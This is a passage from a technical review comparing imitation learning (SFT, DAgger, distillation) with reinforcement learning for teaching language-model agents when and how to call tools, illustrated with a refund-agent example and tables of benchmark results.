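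Accuracy here is measured when the search results are correct. All but one of the changes from DPO and GRPO are within the margin of error. The training sets were small, with at most 258 trajectories for SFT. A Qwen model wrote all the examples for SFT and DPO, which may be why imitating them harmed the other two models more.

The models' hidden states do contain a signal that something is wrong. Right after the executor's reply, probes on three models could predict with almost perfect accuracy whether the agent was about to accept a correct number or a false one. The researchers then shifted the hidden states in the direction associated with false results. A small shift reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58 to 45 per cent and raised its accuracy with false results from 23 to 29 per cent, but the largest shift reduced its accuracy with correct results from 100 to 10 per cent. The other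 two models' accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, because rejecting a false number doesn't give a model the right one.

Kraishan recommends checking values with software as they enter the agent's context. For the refund, a few lines of code could reject a delivery date of 12 October because the lamp was ordered on 5 November. If the customer had ordered on 5 October, the false date would pass this check, and the agent would need another source. It could first ask her when the lamp arrived.

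## Why imitating examples may teach the form of a call but not the judgement

A common view of agent training is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model how to write a call and reinforcement learning (RL) teaches it when a call is worth making. In their survey, Hu and colleagues credit SFT with teaching the syntax and logic of tool use, but consider static training signals often insufficient for exploration and for recovering from errors. The argument behind this view has five premises:

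1. Whether a call is worth making depends on what the learner can do, but an example reflects what its author could do.
2. SFT makes every call in the examples more likely, whether useful or idle, and never shows the learner what a bad call costs.
3. Clean examples contain few failures, so the learner's first mistake takes it into situations for which it has no guidance.
4. A learner that imitates an expert with hidden knowledge may treat its own actions as evidence about the world.
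5. RL samples the learner's own attempts and scores their consequences, so it supplies what imitation leaves out.

### 1. Examples reflect their author's abilities

Suppose a teacher model multiplies three-digit numbers correctly 99 per cent of the time without a calculator, and a student model 60 per cent of the time. The calculator is always right and costs two cents per call, and a wrong answer costs €1. A call would save the teacher an average of one cent in errors, less than the call costs, so the teacher is right to answer directly. It would save the student 40 cents. But the teacher's examples contain only direct answers, and SFT on them makes the student more likely to answer directly too. Unless the student's arithmetic also improves, each direct answer will cost it an average of 38 cents more than a call would.

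The student in this case has imitated the teacher perfectly. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss depends on the task, the example and the model's weights, and has no term for how well the student would do without the tool. A weak teacher who needs the calculator for everything can also create the opposite mismatch by teaching a strong student to overuse it.

Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, observed something similar with images. Their student, a model with 8 billion parameters, could crop a picture, read text in it or run an object detector. They fine-tuned it on trajectories from a much stronger model, and its score on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, fell from 77.5 to 59.7. The teacher tended to crop by writing down the coordinates of a region, which works only for a model that can already see roughly where the object is. The student copied the habit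 and cropped on 54 to 74 per cent of the questions in three benchmarks, but it never used the detector to find the right region. (The examples did help with some tasks. The average error on a counting test fell from 44.7 to 16.1.)

The best objection is that developers can build examples around the student's own successes and failures. The filter that Schick and colleagues used for Toolformer does this. It keeps a call only if

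$$L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}} \ge \tau$$

Here *L*<sub>with</sub> is the model's loss on the words after the call, given the call and its result. *L*<sub>without</sub> is the lower of its losses with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. Words near the call count more than distant ones. The losses come from the same model that will later train on the examples, so the filter selects calls that improve that model's predictions. Suppose τ is 1 and the next word is the answer to a multiplication. If the model already gives the right number a probability of 0.90 and the calculator raises it to 0.99, the loss falls by ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 0.1 and the filter drops the call. If the probability starts at 0.05 instead, the loss falls by about 3.0 and the filter keeps the call.

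Mao and colleagues also sorted their questions by whether the student could answer them alone. Its correct answers became examples of answering directly. For the questions it got wrong, a stronger model proposed tool steps, and after each step a committee of eight models, some of them the student's size, tried to answer from the evidence so far. The steps ended when the committee's score fell or when two in a row didn't improve it. Training on the resulting 4,057 examples left the V\* score unchanged at 77.0. These examples differ from the copied ones in several ways, so comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of sorting by what the student can answer. For instance, the committee also removes steps that help no model of any size.

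Before the RL stage, Mao and colleagues measured the need for tools more directly. The student answered each question 16 times without tools. If it was right at most eight times, it made eight more attempts with tools available. A question counted as clearly needing a tool if at least two of these eight attempts succeeded with a tool and at most one succeeded without. This separates questions that a tool makes solvable from those that are too hard either way. They used the labels to set rewards, but a developer could also use them to choose examples for SFT. A weakness of both methods is that they measure the need for tools only once, before training, while the student's abilities change as it learns.

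### 2. Every demonstrated call counts the same

Suppose that in one example of the refund, the agent opens the shop's product page for no reason before it loads the tracking page. The refund goes through and the example enters the training set. SFT then raises the probability of both the needless visit and the useful one, because every token has a coefficient of 1. According to *ToolOPD* (2026), most turns in a long task are routine, and a few critical decisions, such as the choice of an API or a parameter, usually determine whether the task succeeds. If four of the agent's 400 tokens give the refund amount of €38.50, those four make up 1 per cent of the terms in the loss. No example shows what happens when the agent refunds €61.00 instead.

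Outcome-only RL also reinforces an idle call when it occurs in a successful attempt. But if the call has no effect on success, it will be about as common in failed attempts, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out on average. Plain SFT has no failed attempts to lower that probability, so the student drifts towards the teacher's rate of idle calls.

A small number of bad examples can do a lot of damage. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, trained coding agents on trajectories whose final code passed all the tests. Some of these runs had nevertheless got stuck in loops along the way, for instance reading a file piece by piece over dozens of turns. The researchers removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row:

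| Student | Runs removed | Solved before training | Solved after training, with filter | Solved after training, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 3.6% | 31.2% | 40.0% | 36.4% |

Without the filter, training made the smaller model worse. A looping run contains many nearly identical actions, and each one adds to the loss, so these runs influence training out of proportion to their number.

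The table also supports the obvious objection, since a filter of two simple rules solved much of the problem. Filtering gets harder when idle calls are less blatant, because someone then has to define a good trajectory. AutoTraj, the training method in *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), scores trajectories with correct answers for confidence, length and repetition. A trajectory scores zero for confidence if it contains words such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck". This will remove some needless hesitation, but it also penalises an agent that had good reason to doubt a tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a similar problem with examples of declining a request. Depending on how these were filtered, a small model trained on them learned either not to call tools or not to decline.

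Developers can also show the learner bad calls and mark them as bad, as in DPO. AutoTraj pairs each low-quality trajectory with a repaired version and uses the pairs to train a reward model, which then scores attempts during RL. Both methods use a fixed set of examples, so fixed data can include negative evidence. But they go beyond imitation, because the learner no longer just reproduces what it sees.

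### 3. Mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations

Each call an agent makes changes what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors of imitation can therefore compound. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each of which costs at most 1 if it goes wrong, and the student departs from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert encounters. The total expected cost *J* then satisfies

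$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The *T*² arises because the student has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the expected number of wrong steps depends heavily on whether the student can recover:

| Steps in the task | Student recovers at once | Student never recovers | Upper bound, *T*²ε |
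|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 25.3 | 64 |

If the task grows from 20 to 40 steps, a student that recovers from mistakes makes twice as many wrong steps, and one that doesn't makes 3.7 times as many.

A language model's failed calls and confused reasoning stay in its context, so its own earlier text can be part of what makes a situation unfamiliar. Lauffer and colleagues measured how far the contexts of two imitation-trained students drifted from those of their expert on ten coding problems. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. This confirms that the students' contexts drifted, but it doesn't show how much of the drift was harmful, because two agents can reach the same solution by different routes.

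The classic remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced:

1. Train the student on the expert's trajectories.
2. Let the student act, with the expert taking some of the turns if necessary.
3. For every situation that comes up, record what the expert would do there.
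4. Add these records to the data, retrain the student on all of it, and repeat.

The extra cost is then at most about *uT*ε, plus a constant. ε is the student's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. In the refund, opening the wrong page adds one call, so *u* is small. If the agent pays the wrong card, even an expert may be unable to get the money back, so *u* can be large. When a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* is as large as *T*, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of ordinary imitation.

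Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the method to coding agents. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher was picked at random to act, with the teacher picked less often over time. Whoever acted, the teacher supplied the action to imitate. A student with 8 billion parameters solved 23.4 per cent of tasks after SFT on the teacher's own successful runs and 29.8 per cent after DAgger. Both versions trained the student to reproduce the teacher's actions token by token, so the gain came from training on different situations.

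Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler variant. The student worked alone for a random number of turns, up to 30, and the expert then finished the job. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs that passed the tests and trained only on the expert's part. A student trained on 961 of these runs and 961 ordinary expert runs solved 23 more of 500 tasks than one trained on 2,000 ordinary runs.

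A fixed dataset can also include recoveries, as Shen and colleagues' training set does. AutoTraj's repairs are less useful for teaching recovery because a language model regenerates the whole failed trajectory. If the new version scores well, the student imitates that version from the start, so it practises a cleaner route to the answer without practising how to recover from its own mistake.

A deeper objection is that SFT may not suffer from compounding errors at all. The *T*² bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how small the error rate becomes when the learner minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the one SFT uses. Longer examples contain more actions that a wrong model would get wrong, so they also rule out wrong models faster. The analysis makes three assumptions:

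- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The student uses the same weights at every step.
- Some setting of those weights reproduces the expert exactly.

The chance that the student departs from the expert at any point in a run then depends on the number of examples but not on the length of the run. Errors can compound only after such a departure. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, querying the expert during the student's own runs can't improve on this guarantee.

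A small student of a much larger teacher will often violate the third assumption. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if no setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher, next-token training can produce a student whose mismatch with the teacher grows in proportion to the length of the text, even when a much better setting exists. The same limit applies to any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including DAgger. So compounding errors may partly result from the gap in ability between teacher and student described in the first premise. If so, an expert's advice on the student's own runs would reduce the problem but not remove it.

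### 4. An agent can mistake its own guess for evidence

Suppose the shop keeps its orders in two databases, one for Europe and one for America, and an employee records the training examples. The employee's screen shows which database holds each order, so the first lookup in every recording succeeds. The model's context doesn't show this, so a model trained on the recordings has to guess which database to search. If it tries Europe, it treats its own guess as proof that the order is European, because every recording that begins with a European lookup is about a European order. If the lookup returns nothing, the model may report that the order doesn't exist instead of trying America.

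Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. When an expert who knows a hidden fact θ takes an action *a* and observes a result *o*, an onlooker can learn about θ from both:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

If the learner chose the action itself without knowing θ, the action is no evidence about θ, and the middle factor must be dropped. A model trained to predict the expert's next action keeps that factor, so it treats its own action as evidence about θ.

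Their example is a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best, and plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The learner has a perfect model of all this but doesn't know which machine is best. It picks one and keeps losing. From these figures one can work out how likely the learner should think it is that this machine is the best, in per cent:

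| Losses in a row | Own choices treated as evidence | Own choices not treated as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 33 | 8 |
| 2 | 50 | 3 |
| 3 | 67 | 1 |

The imitator becomes more confident in a machine with every loss, because it treats its own choices as an expert's, and an expert would hardly have kept playing a bad machine. In one run that Ortega and colleagues show, the imitator played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. An agent that repeats a failing tool call could in principle be making the same mistake.

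More examples don't help, because the imitator already makes the correct inference about an expert. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result, which requires a student that can reproduce the expert. No student can do that if the expert sees information the student doesn't.

Ortega and colleagues themselves raise the best objection, which is that the effect is negligible if the observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. Many tools do return clear answers. The problem also disappears if the teacher sees only what the student will see, but that isn't always so in practice. In *MLToolBench*, the teacher had written guidance that the student never saw. The examples in *Shaking the foundations* are also toy problems, so they don't show how often self-delusion affects real agents. Woo and colleagues found that a recorded failure usually makes a repeat less likely, which suggests that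 self-delusion doesn't dominate in most current models.

When the expert knows something the student doesn't, Ortega and colleagues recommend that the student choose its own actions during training while the expert supplies the action it would have taken. This helps with self-delusion because the student sees its own wrong guesses followed by the expert's corrections. DAgger collects its data in a similar way, but its purpose is to cover the situations a student will meet.

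### 5. What trial and error adds

Suppose the student trains with RL and tries a multiplication eight times, four with the calculator and four without. All four attempts with the calculator succeed, but only two of the others do. Under GRPO, each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The attempts with the calculator therefore average +0.58 and those without it −0.58, so training makes the call more likely. A teacher's ability to multiply without a calculator doesn't affect this. The attempts also include the student's own mistakes and their consequences, and each attempt is scored on its outcome, regardless of what an expert would have done.

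How much this helps depends on the reward. If the student could do the sum with or without the call, all eight attempts would score 1 and none would have an advantage, so training wouldn't discourage the needless call. The reward has to penalise calls to do that. Similarly, a refund agent that never asks for the customer's consent will keep that habit if the reward depends only on the final state of the database.

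The agent also has to try the right action now and then. If it calls the calculator once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts will contain a call. An agent that first learned from a stronger teacher to answer directly may call it this rarely, and then the poor examples also leave too few calls for RL to reinforce. The training environment also has to contain the relevant failures. If the payments API never times out during training, trial and error won't teach the agent to check whether a payment went through before sending it again.

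Training a model on its own attempts isn't enough. When Lauffer and colleagues fine-tuned two student models on the models' own successful runs, the smaller one barely improved and the larger one got much worse. This supervised fine-tuning had no mechanism for making the actions that had led to failure less likely. Full RL can also go wrong. When Mao and colleagues rewarded only the outcome, their model stopped calling tools altogether, apparently because each call added another chance to fail.

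### How much of the problem is imitation itself

Most of the argument concerns the datasets that developers commonly use. Developers can still use imitation but choose examples according to the student's own results, so that the examples match its needs much better. They can also ask an expert what to do in the situations the student reaches, so that the examples include how to recover from its mistakes. Self-delusion arises because the expert and the student have different information. More examples of the same kind won't fix that, but a different teacher might.

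Imitation itself has narrower limits. Plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can only raise the probability of what the examples contain, and it scores the model by how well it matches them. The consequences of an action affect training only through which examples are chosen. If every expert run opens the product page, the model cannot learn from those runs that the visit is useless or that a shorter route exists.

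### On-policy distillation

One method goes part of the way from imitation to RL. In on-policy distillation, the student acts, and a teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student wrote. Training raises the tokens that the teacher considers more probable than the student did and lowers the others. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the weight is ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.8. *Which Successes Make Good References?* (2026) notes that developers have adopted the method in the post-training of frontier models. Li, Qiang and colleagues describe it and its neighbours with one formula, in which they differ as follows:

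| Method | Who produces the situations | Whose actions the training adjusts | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | Teacher's | Always 1 |
| DAgger | Teacher and student | Teacher's | Always 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student's | Positive or negative, from the teacher's probabilities |
| RL | Student | Student's | Positive or negative, from the reward |

On-policy distillation thus covers the student's own mistakes and can discourage unnecessary calls, but it still judges each call by the teacher's standard. A teacher that can multiply without a calculator may give a low probability to a calculator call that the student needs. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that the difference between the two models' probabilities doesn't show whether the teacher's guidance will help a particular student. It proposes adjusting the weight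 given to that guidance according to how the student's continuations turn out.

The teacher also scores each token without seeing how the attempt ends. The method may fail because the student strays into situations where the teacher's scores are unreliable. In line with this, *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the teacher assigns the student's text lower and lower probability as a run goes on, and that longer training doesn't help. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested this explanation by letting the teacher take over where the two models disagreed most. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the teacher finished 27.5 per cent of these tasks and the student 18.6 per cent. In two other environments, the teacher led by about 4 points. The teacher could therefore still act usefully in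 these situations, though it didn't always succeed.

However, the teacher rarely lowered the score for one more search or one more look around, because each such step seems reasonable when judged on its own. Students trained on these scores ran out of turns in a third of the test episodes in two environments and in more than half in the remaining one. Outcome-based RL would have given those episodes a score of zero.

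When the teacher had one of its own successful endings in its context, it gave lower probabilities to the student's hesitation and searching. Zhao and Yu then trained the teacher to give these revised probabilities without seeing the ending. On simulated household tasks, a student with 4 billion parameters succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time with the revised probabilities and 65.8 per cent with the original ones. The method needs no task reward, but the teacher has to play many episodes to the end before it can evaluate the intermediate steps.

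## What experiments comparing the two kinds of training found

If the arguments for RL are right, a model that learns from its own attempts should judge its tools better than one that copies examples. Several groups have trained the same model both ways to test this. A fair comparison needs the same base model, tasks and information. If the program that scores the RL attempts has the correct call, the SFT examples should include it too. Computation should also match, because in RL the model makes several attempts at each task, while in SFT it often trains on a single answer.

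The test should include tools that were not in the model's training, since a model can memorize when to call a familiar one. It should also measure judgement directly, for instance by how often the model declines to call a tool when none fits.

### The early case for RL

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained four small models with GRPO on 4,000 tasks, each with a reference call or set of calls. Their reward gives partial credit. For a task with one reference call that has *m* inputs, it is

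$$R = F + 6\,\frac{n + k + v}{m + 2} - 3$$

*F* is 1 if the output has the required parts in the right order, and 0 otherwise. *n* is 1 if the tool's name is right. *k* is the number of input names that appear in both calls divided by the number that appear in either. *v* is the number of inputs with the right value. The total ranges from −3 to 4.

Suppose the reference call for the refund has four inputs: the order, the item, the amount and the card. Some possible attempts would score as follows:

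| Attempt | *F* | *n* | *k* | *v* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Right item, but €61.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Card left out | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Item number and price of the bulbs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| An ordinary reply and no call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Partial credit lets the model learn from a group of attempts even when none is fully right. But the reward depends only on how closely a call resembles the reference, not on what the call would do. The call that overpays the customer by €22.50 therefore scores higher than the one without a card, which the payments API would reject.

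Qian and colleagues also cut longer conversations into single steps and supplied the correct history for each, so the model never had to deal with the results of its own earlier mistakes during training. In theory, learning to deal with them is one of the main advantages of RL.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same 4,000 tasks. The main test was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks calls against reference answers and includes questions for which none of the available tools is relevant. The scores in per cent were:

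| Model | Overall: untrained | Overall: SFT | Overall: RL | Declined irrelevant tools: untrained | Declined: SFT | Declined: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 82.5 | 71.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 75.1 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 62.7 | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 66.1 | 78.3 | 62.2 |

RL had the better overall score on the three Qwen models and tied on Llama. On declining irrelevant tools, which is a closer measure of judgement, RL scored higher on two models and lower on the other two. After RL, the smallest Qwen model and Llama declined irrelevant tools less often than before any training. The untrained 1.5B model declined them 82.5 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show good judgement, because it also called a tool in only 44 per cent of the cases where one was relevant.

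Qian and colleagues report that RL helped with unfamiliar programming languages and with declining irrelevant tools, neither of which they deliberately included in training. However, they show this for Qwen2.5-3B, the model with which RL gave its best results at declining tools.

On API-Bank, a separate test with 73 tools, RL beat SFT on all four models by 15 to 18 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B, this was mostly because SFT made the model worse. The untrained model scored 62.5 per cent, the RL version 64.7 and the SFT version 47.1. On every model, SFT with 400 selected examples led to higher API-Bank scores than SFT with all 4,000, so the examples were evidently a poor match for the models being trained. The two methods also used different amounts of computation. RL went through the tasks 15 times with four attempts each, or 60 attempts per task.

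### RL alone, SFT alone, and both

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, also found RL ahead of SFT on BFCL, and they tested ways of combining the two. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples. The overall BFCL scores were:

| Training | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2 |
| SFT, one pass through the examples | 34.0 |
| SFT, best version | 69.8 |
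| RL alone | 77.1 |
| One pass of SFT, then RL | 77.2 |
| Best SFT version, then RL | 76.1 |
| CHORD, with a declining share of SFT | 77.6 |
| CHORD, with weighted tokens | 78.5 |

These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Untrained Llama-3.2-3B scored 22.1 per cent in *ToolRL* and 46.2 per cent here, so the test setup alone can change a score by more than most training methods do.

RL had the advantage of 5,000 tasks to learn from, compared with 500 for SFT, but the researchers picked the best SFT version by its score on the test set, which favours SFT. In mathematics tests with a different student model, the best SFT version beat RL alone on all three competition sets, for example by 55.9 to 52.1 per cent on AMC problems.

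The researchers suggest that this depends partly on the teacher's style. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, writes at length, which helps with mathematics but not with short tool calls. Its tool-use examples averaged 315 tokens. The best SFT version wrote 527 tokens per answer, and the model trained with RL alone wrote 118. The researchers argue that SFT first disrupts the student's own habits, and that the student then adapts to the teacher's habits and eventually overfits to the examples. They observed this sequence in mathematics, and the low tool-use score after one pass of SFT would fit its first stage.

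CHORD, their own method, runs both kinds of training at once and minimises

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

In one version, μ starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.05, so the student gradually moves from imitation to trial and error. The other version keeps μ at 0.1 and weights each token of an example by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the student already gives it. A token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with probability 0.01 or 0.99 gets about 0.01. The student therefore learns mostly from tokens it is unsure about, and unusual phrasing from the teacher has little effect. The gain over RL alone was 1.4 points on BFCL, compared with about 10 on AMC problems.

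*One Policy Is Enough*, the study of chemistry tools, came out the other way. Its questions need two to six calls each, and the researchers trained three models in every combination. They compared each model's calls with the reference using the F1 score, which falls if the model leaves out a needed call or adds a needless one. A language model also judged the final answers. In the table, the F1 score is on a scale of 0 to 100, and the answers are in per cent:

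| Model and measure | Untrained | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, F1 for tool choice | 85.6 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, F1 for tool choice | 51.3 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, F1 for tool choice | 80.2 | 93.4 | 84.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers | 54.0 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers | 24.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, correct answers | 53.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

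SFT alone beat RL alone throughout. Its lead in correct answers is partly an artefact, because the SFT examples ended with a complete answer while the RL reward scored only the tool calls. RL therefore did not reward better answers, and running it after SFT made Llama's answers worse. The lead in tool choice is harder to explain this way, since both methods learned tool choice from the same reference calls. The researchers attribute it to SFT learning from every token of a reference, whereas RL gets one number per attempt. For two of the three models, though, the lead in tool choice is under 1.5 points on 200 questions.

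Models trained with RL alone tended to leave out calls. Qwen3-4B made only 77 per cent of the reference calls after RL, compared with 93 per cent after SFT, although the calls it made were right about as often. Every question in the test required tools, so the study can't show which method better teaches a model when not to use them.

The researchers credit RL with teaching the model to repair failed calls, which the reference examples couldn't have taught because they contain only successful calls. In one run, the model misspelled the name of an input, read the error message and sent a corrected call. But it may have been able to do this before any training, and the researchers don't compare how often the trained and untrained models repair their calls.

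The closest match in training data is in Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), *From Failure to Mastery*. They looked for tools that two small models used wrongly, built 27,000 trajectories around them, and trained Qwen3-4B on these trajectories with either SFT or RL. The overall BFCL score rose from 62.1 per cent to 73.7 with SFT and 79.1 with RL. The tasks with several turns include two sets that test judgement, one where a needed tool is missing and one where the user leaves out a needed detail:

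| Tasks | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks with several turns | 22.1 | 49.7 | 63.1 |
| Needed tool missing | 21.0 | 49.1 | 64.5 |
| Needed detail missing | 15.5 | 41.4 | 50.5 |

RL did better on each, but SFT on the same data achieved roughly two thirds to three quarters of the improvement. The choice of data mattered about as much as the method. When Hao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on their own examples, the model scored 69.6 per cent overall, compared with 58.6 to 62.9 per cent when trained on three earlier collections. That gap of 7 to 11 points compares with 5 points between SFT and RL on Qwen3-4B. Leaving the hardest queries out of RL training also lowered the score on tasks with several turns from 63.1 to 54.4 per cent.

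### Examples of recovery

Shen and colleagues improved an agent somewhat by fine-tuning it on examples with corrected mistakes. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains. They inserted failures such as timeouts and refused permissions into existing trajectories, had GPT-5 write a suitable recovery for each, and fine-tuned four models on more than 50,000 of the resulting trajectories.

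Their headline figure is a rise in the recovery rate, the share of failures that the agent handles properly, from 23.75 to 89.86 per cent. (The results table has 89.68, so one of the two is probably a slip.) The lower number belongs to an untrained Gemma-3-12B. A fairer baseline is the same model fine-tuned on successful trajectories only, which recovered from 32.8 per cent of failures. The finished system also had help when it ran. After an error, it looked up the most similar case in a list of about 55 failures and applied the recovery listed there. Separating the two gives these recovery rates in per cent:

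| Model | Untrained | SFT on successes | SFT on recoveries | SFT on recoveries, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

Three of the models scored 29 to 40 points higher when trained on recoveries than when trained on successes, which is strong evidence that the content of the examples was a large part of the problem. Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing from training on recoveries until it also had the list.

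The list of recovery actions may even help more than the training on recoveries. Vuddanti and colleagues also tested a system based on an earlier method called CRITIC, in which a second model checks each call and the agent picks from a list of ready-made recovery actions. It recovered from 63 to 90 per cent of failures, and on every model it beat the version trained on recoveries without the list. This agrees with Woo and colleagues' finding that agents do much better when they are told what kind of error they face.

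The test also favours the method, because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the runs against guidelines that specified the expected recovery. The study didn't train a version with RL, so it can't show whether trial and error would have taught recovery better.

### Does imitation only memorise?

The dispute about tools is part of a wider one about whether SFT teaches anything beyond its examples. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on a card game and a navigation task, then tested it under different rules. In the card game, the model had to use the values of four cards in a calculation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the commands changed from compass directions to "left" and "right".

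Both methods started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT, and used the same amount of further computation. With text input, RL raised the share of correct navigation steps under the new rules from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while more SFT reduced it to 1.3 per cent. In the card game, RL raised the success rate from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, while more SFT lowered it to 3.4 per cent. An agent that had memorised the inputs of `issue_refund` in the same way would keep using the old inputs after the shop changed the tool.

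The experiment doesn't support skipping SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the untuned model in the card game, every run failed because the model's answers were too rambling to earn useful rewards. RL also couldn't fix a model that had had too much SFT.

Later work attributes much of the gap between SFT and RL to the examples used for SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) points out that the usual SFT data repeat the same instructions, so the model can learn the task without using them. When the examples had varied instructions and written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL on that study's puzzles, which included harder versions than those in training.

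Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at the amount of data instead. In RL, the model usually makes eight attempts at each question, while in SFT it trains on one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8 per cent. SFT with one answer per question did worse than RL. SFT nearly matched RL when it used as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000. It matched RL when about 98,000 incorrect attempts were added, perhaps because wrong solutions often contain useful steps. SFT on a mixture with a tenth of the answers from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, did better than RL.

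The other nine tenths came from the model that Hou and colleagues had already trained with RL. Their result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but someone still has to run the RL first. Training on answers from Qwen3-14B alone generalised less well than training on those from the RL-trained student, although Qwen3-14B is the stronger model. That supports the argument that training examples should suit the student.

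Answer formatting may also explain some of the original gap. MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve sets, has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, so guessing should get about 10 per cent right. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1 per cent, which suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find its answers. The RL model scored 45.7 per cent. That difference alone accounts for 3.7 points of the gap in the overall average.

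Neither rebuttal involved tools, and a model that can handle a new rule in a puzzle may still call a search engine for things it already knows.

### Measuring the decision to call

Little work compares SFT with RL on the decision to call a tool, and none of it meets all the conditions for a fair test. The most useful benchmark is *When2Call*, by Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025). Each of its 3,652 questions offers four responses: answer directly, call a tool, ask for a missing detail, or admit that the available tools can't help. A direct answer is always wrong, because every question needs outside information. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model recognises that its tools are unsuitable, but not whether it calls tools it doesn't need.

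Ross and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters in three ways. The first was SFT on ordinary collections of tool calls, and the second added examples of asking and declining. The third began with the ordinary SFT and then used preference optimisation on pairs of right and wrong responses. The results in per cent were:

| Measure | Ordinary SFT | SFT with asking and declining | Preference optimisation |
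|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice on *When2Call* | 49.1 | 68.2 | 70.0 |
| Tool call chosen when there were no tools | 19 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Correct calls on BFCL | 62.2 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant tools declined on BFCL | 36.3 | 61.0 | 78.1 |

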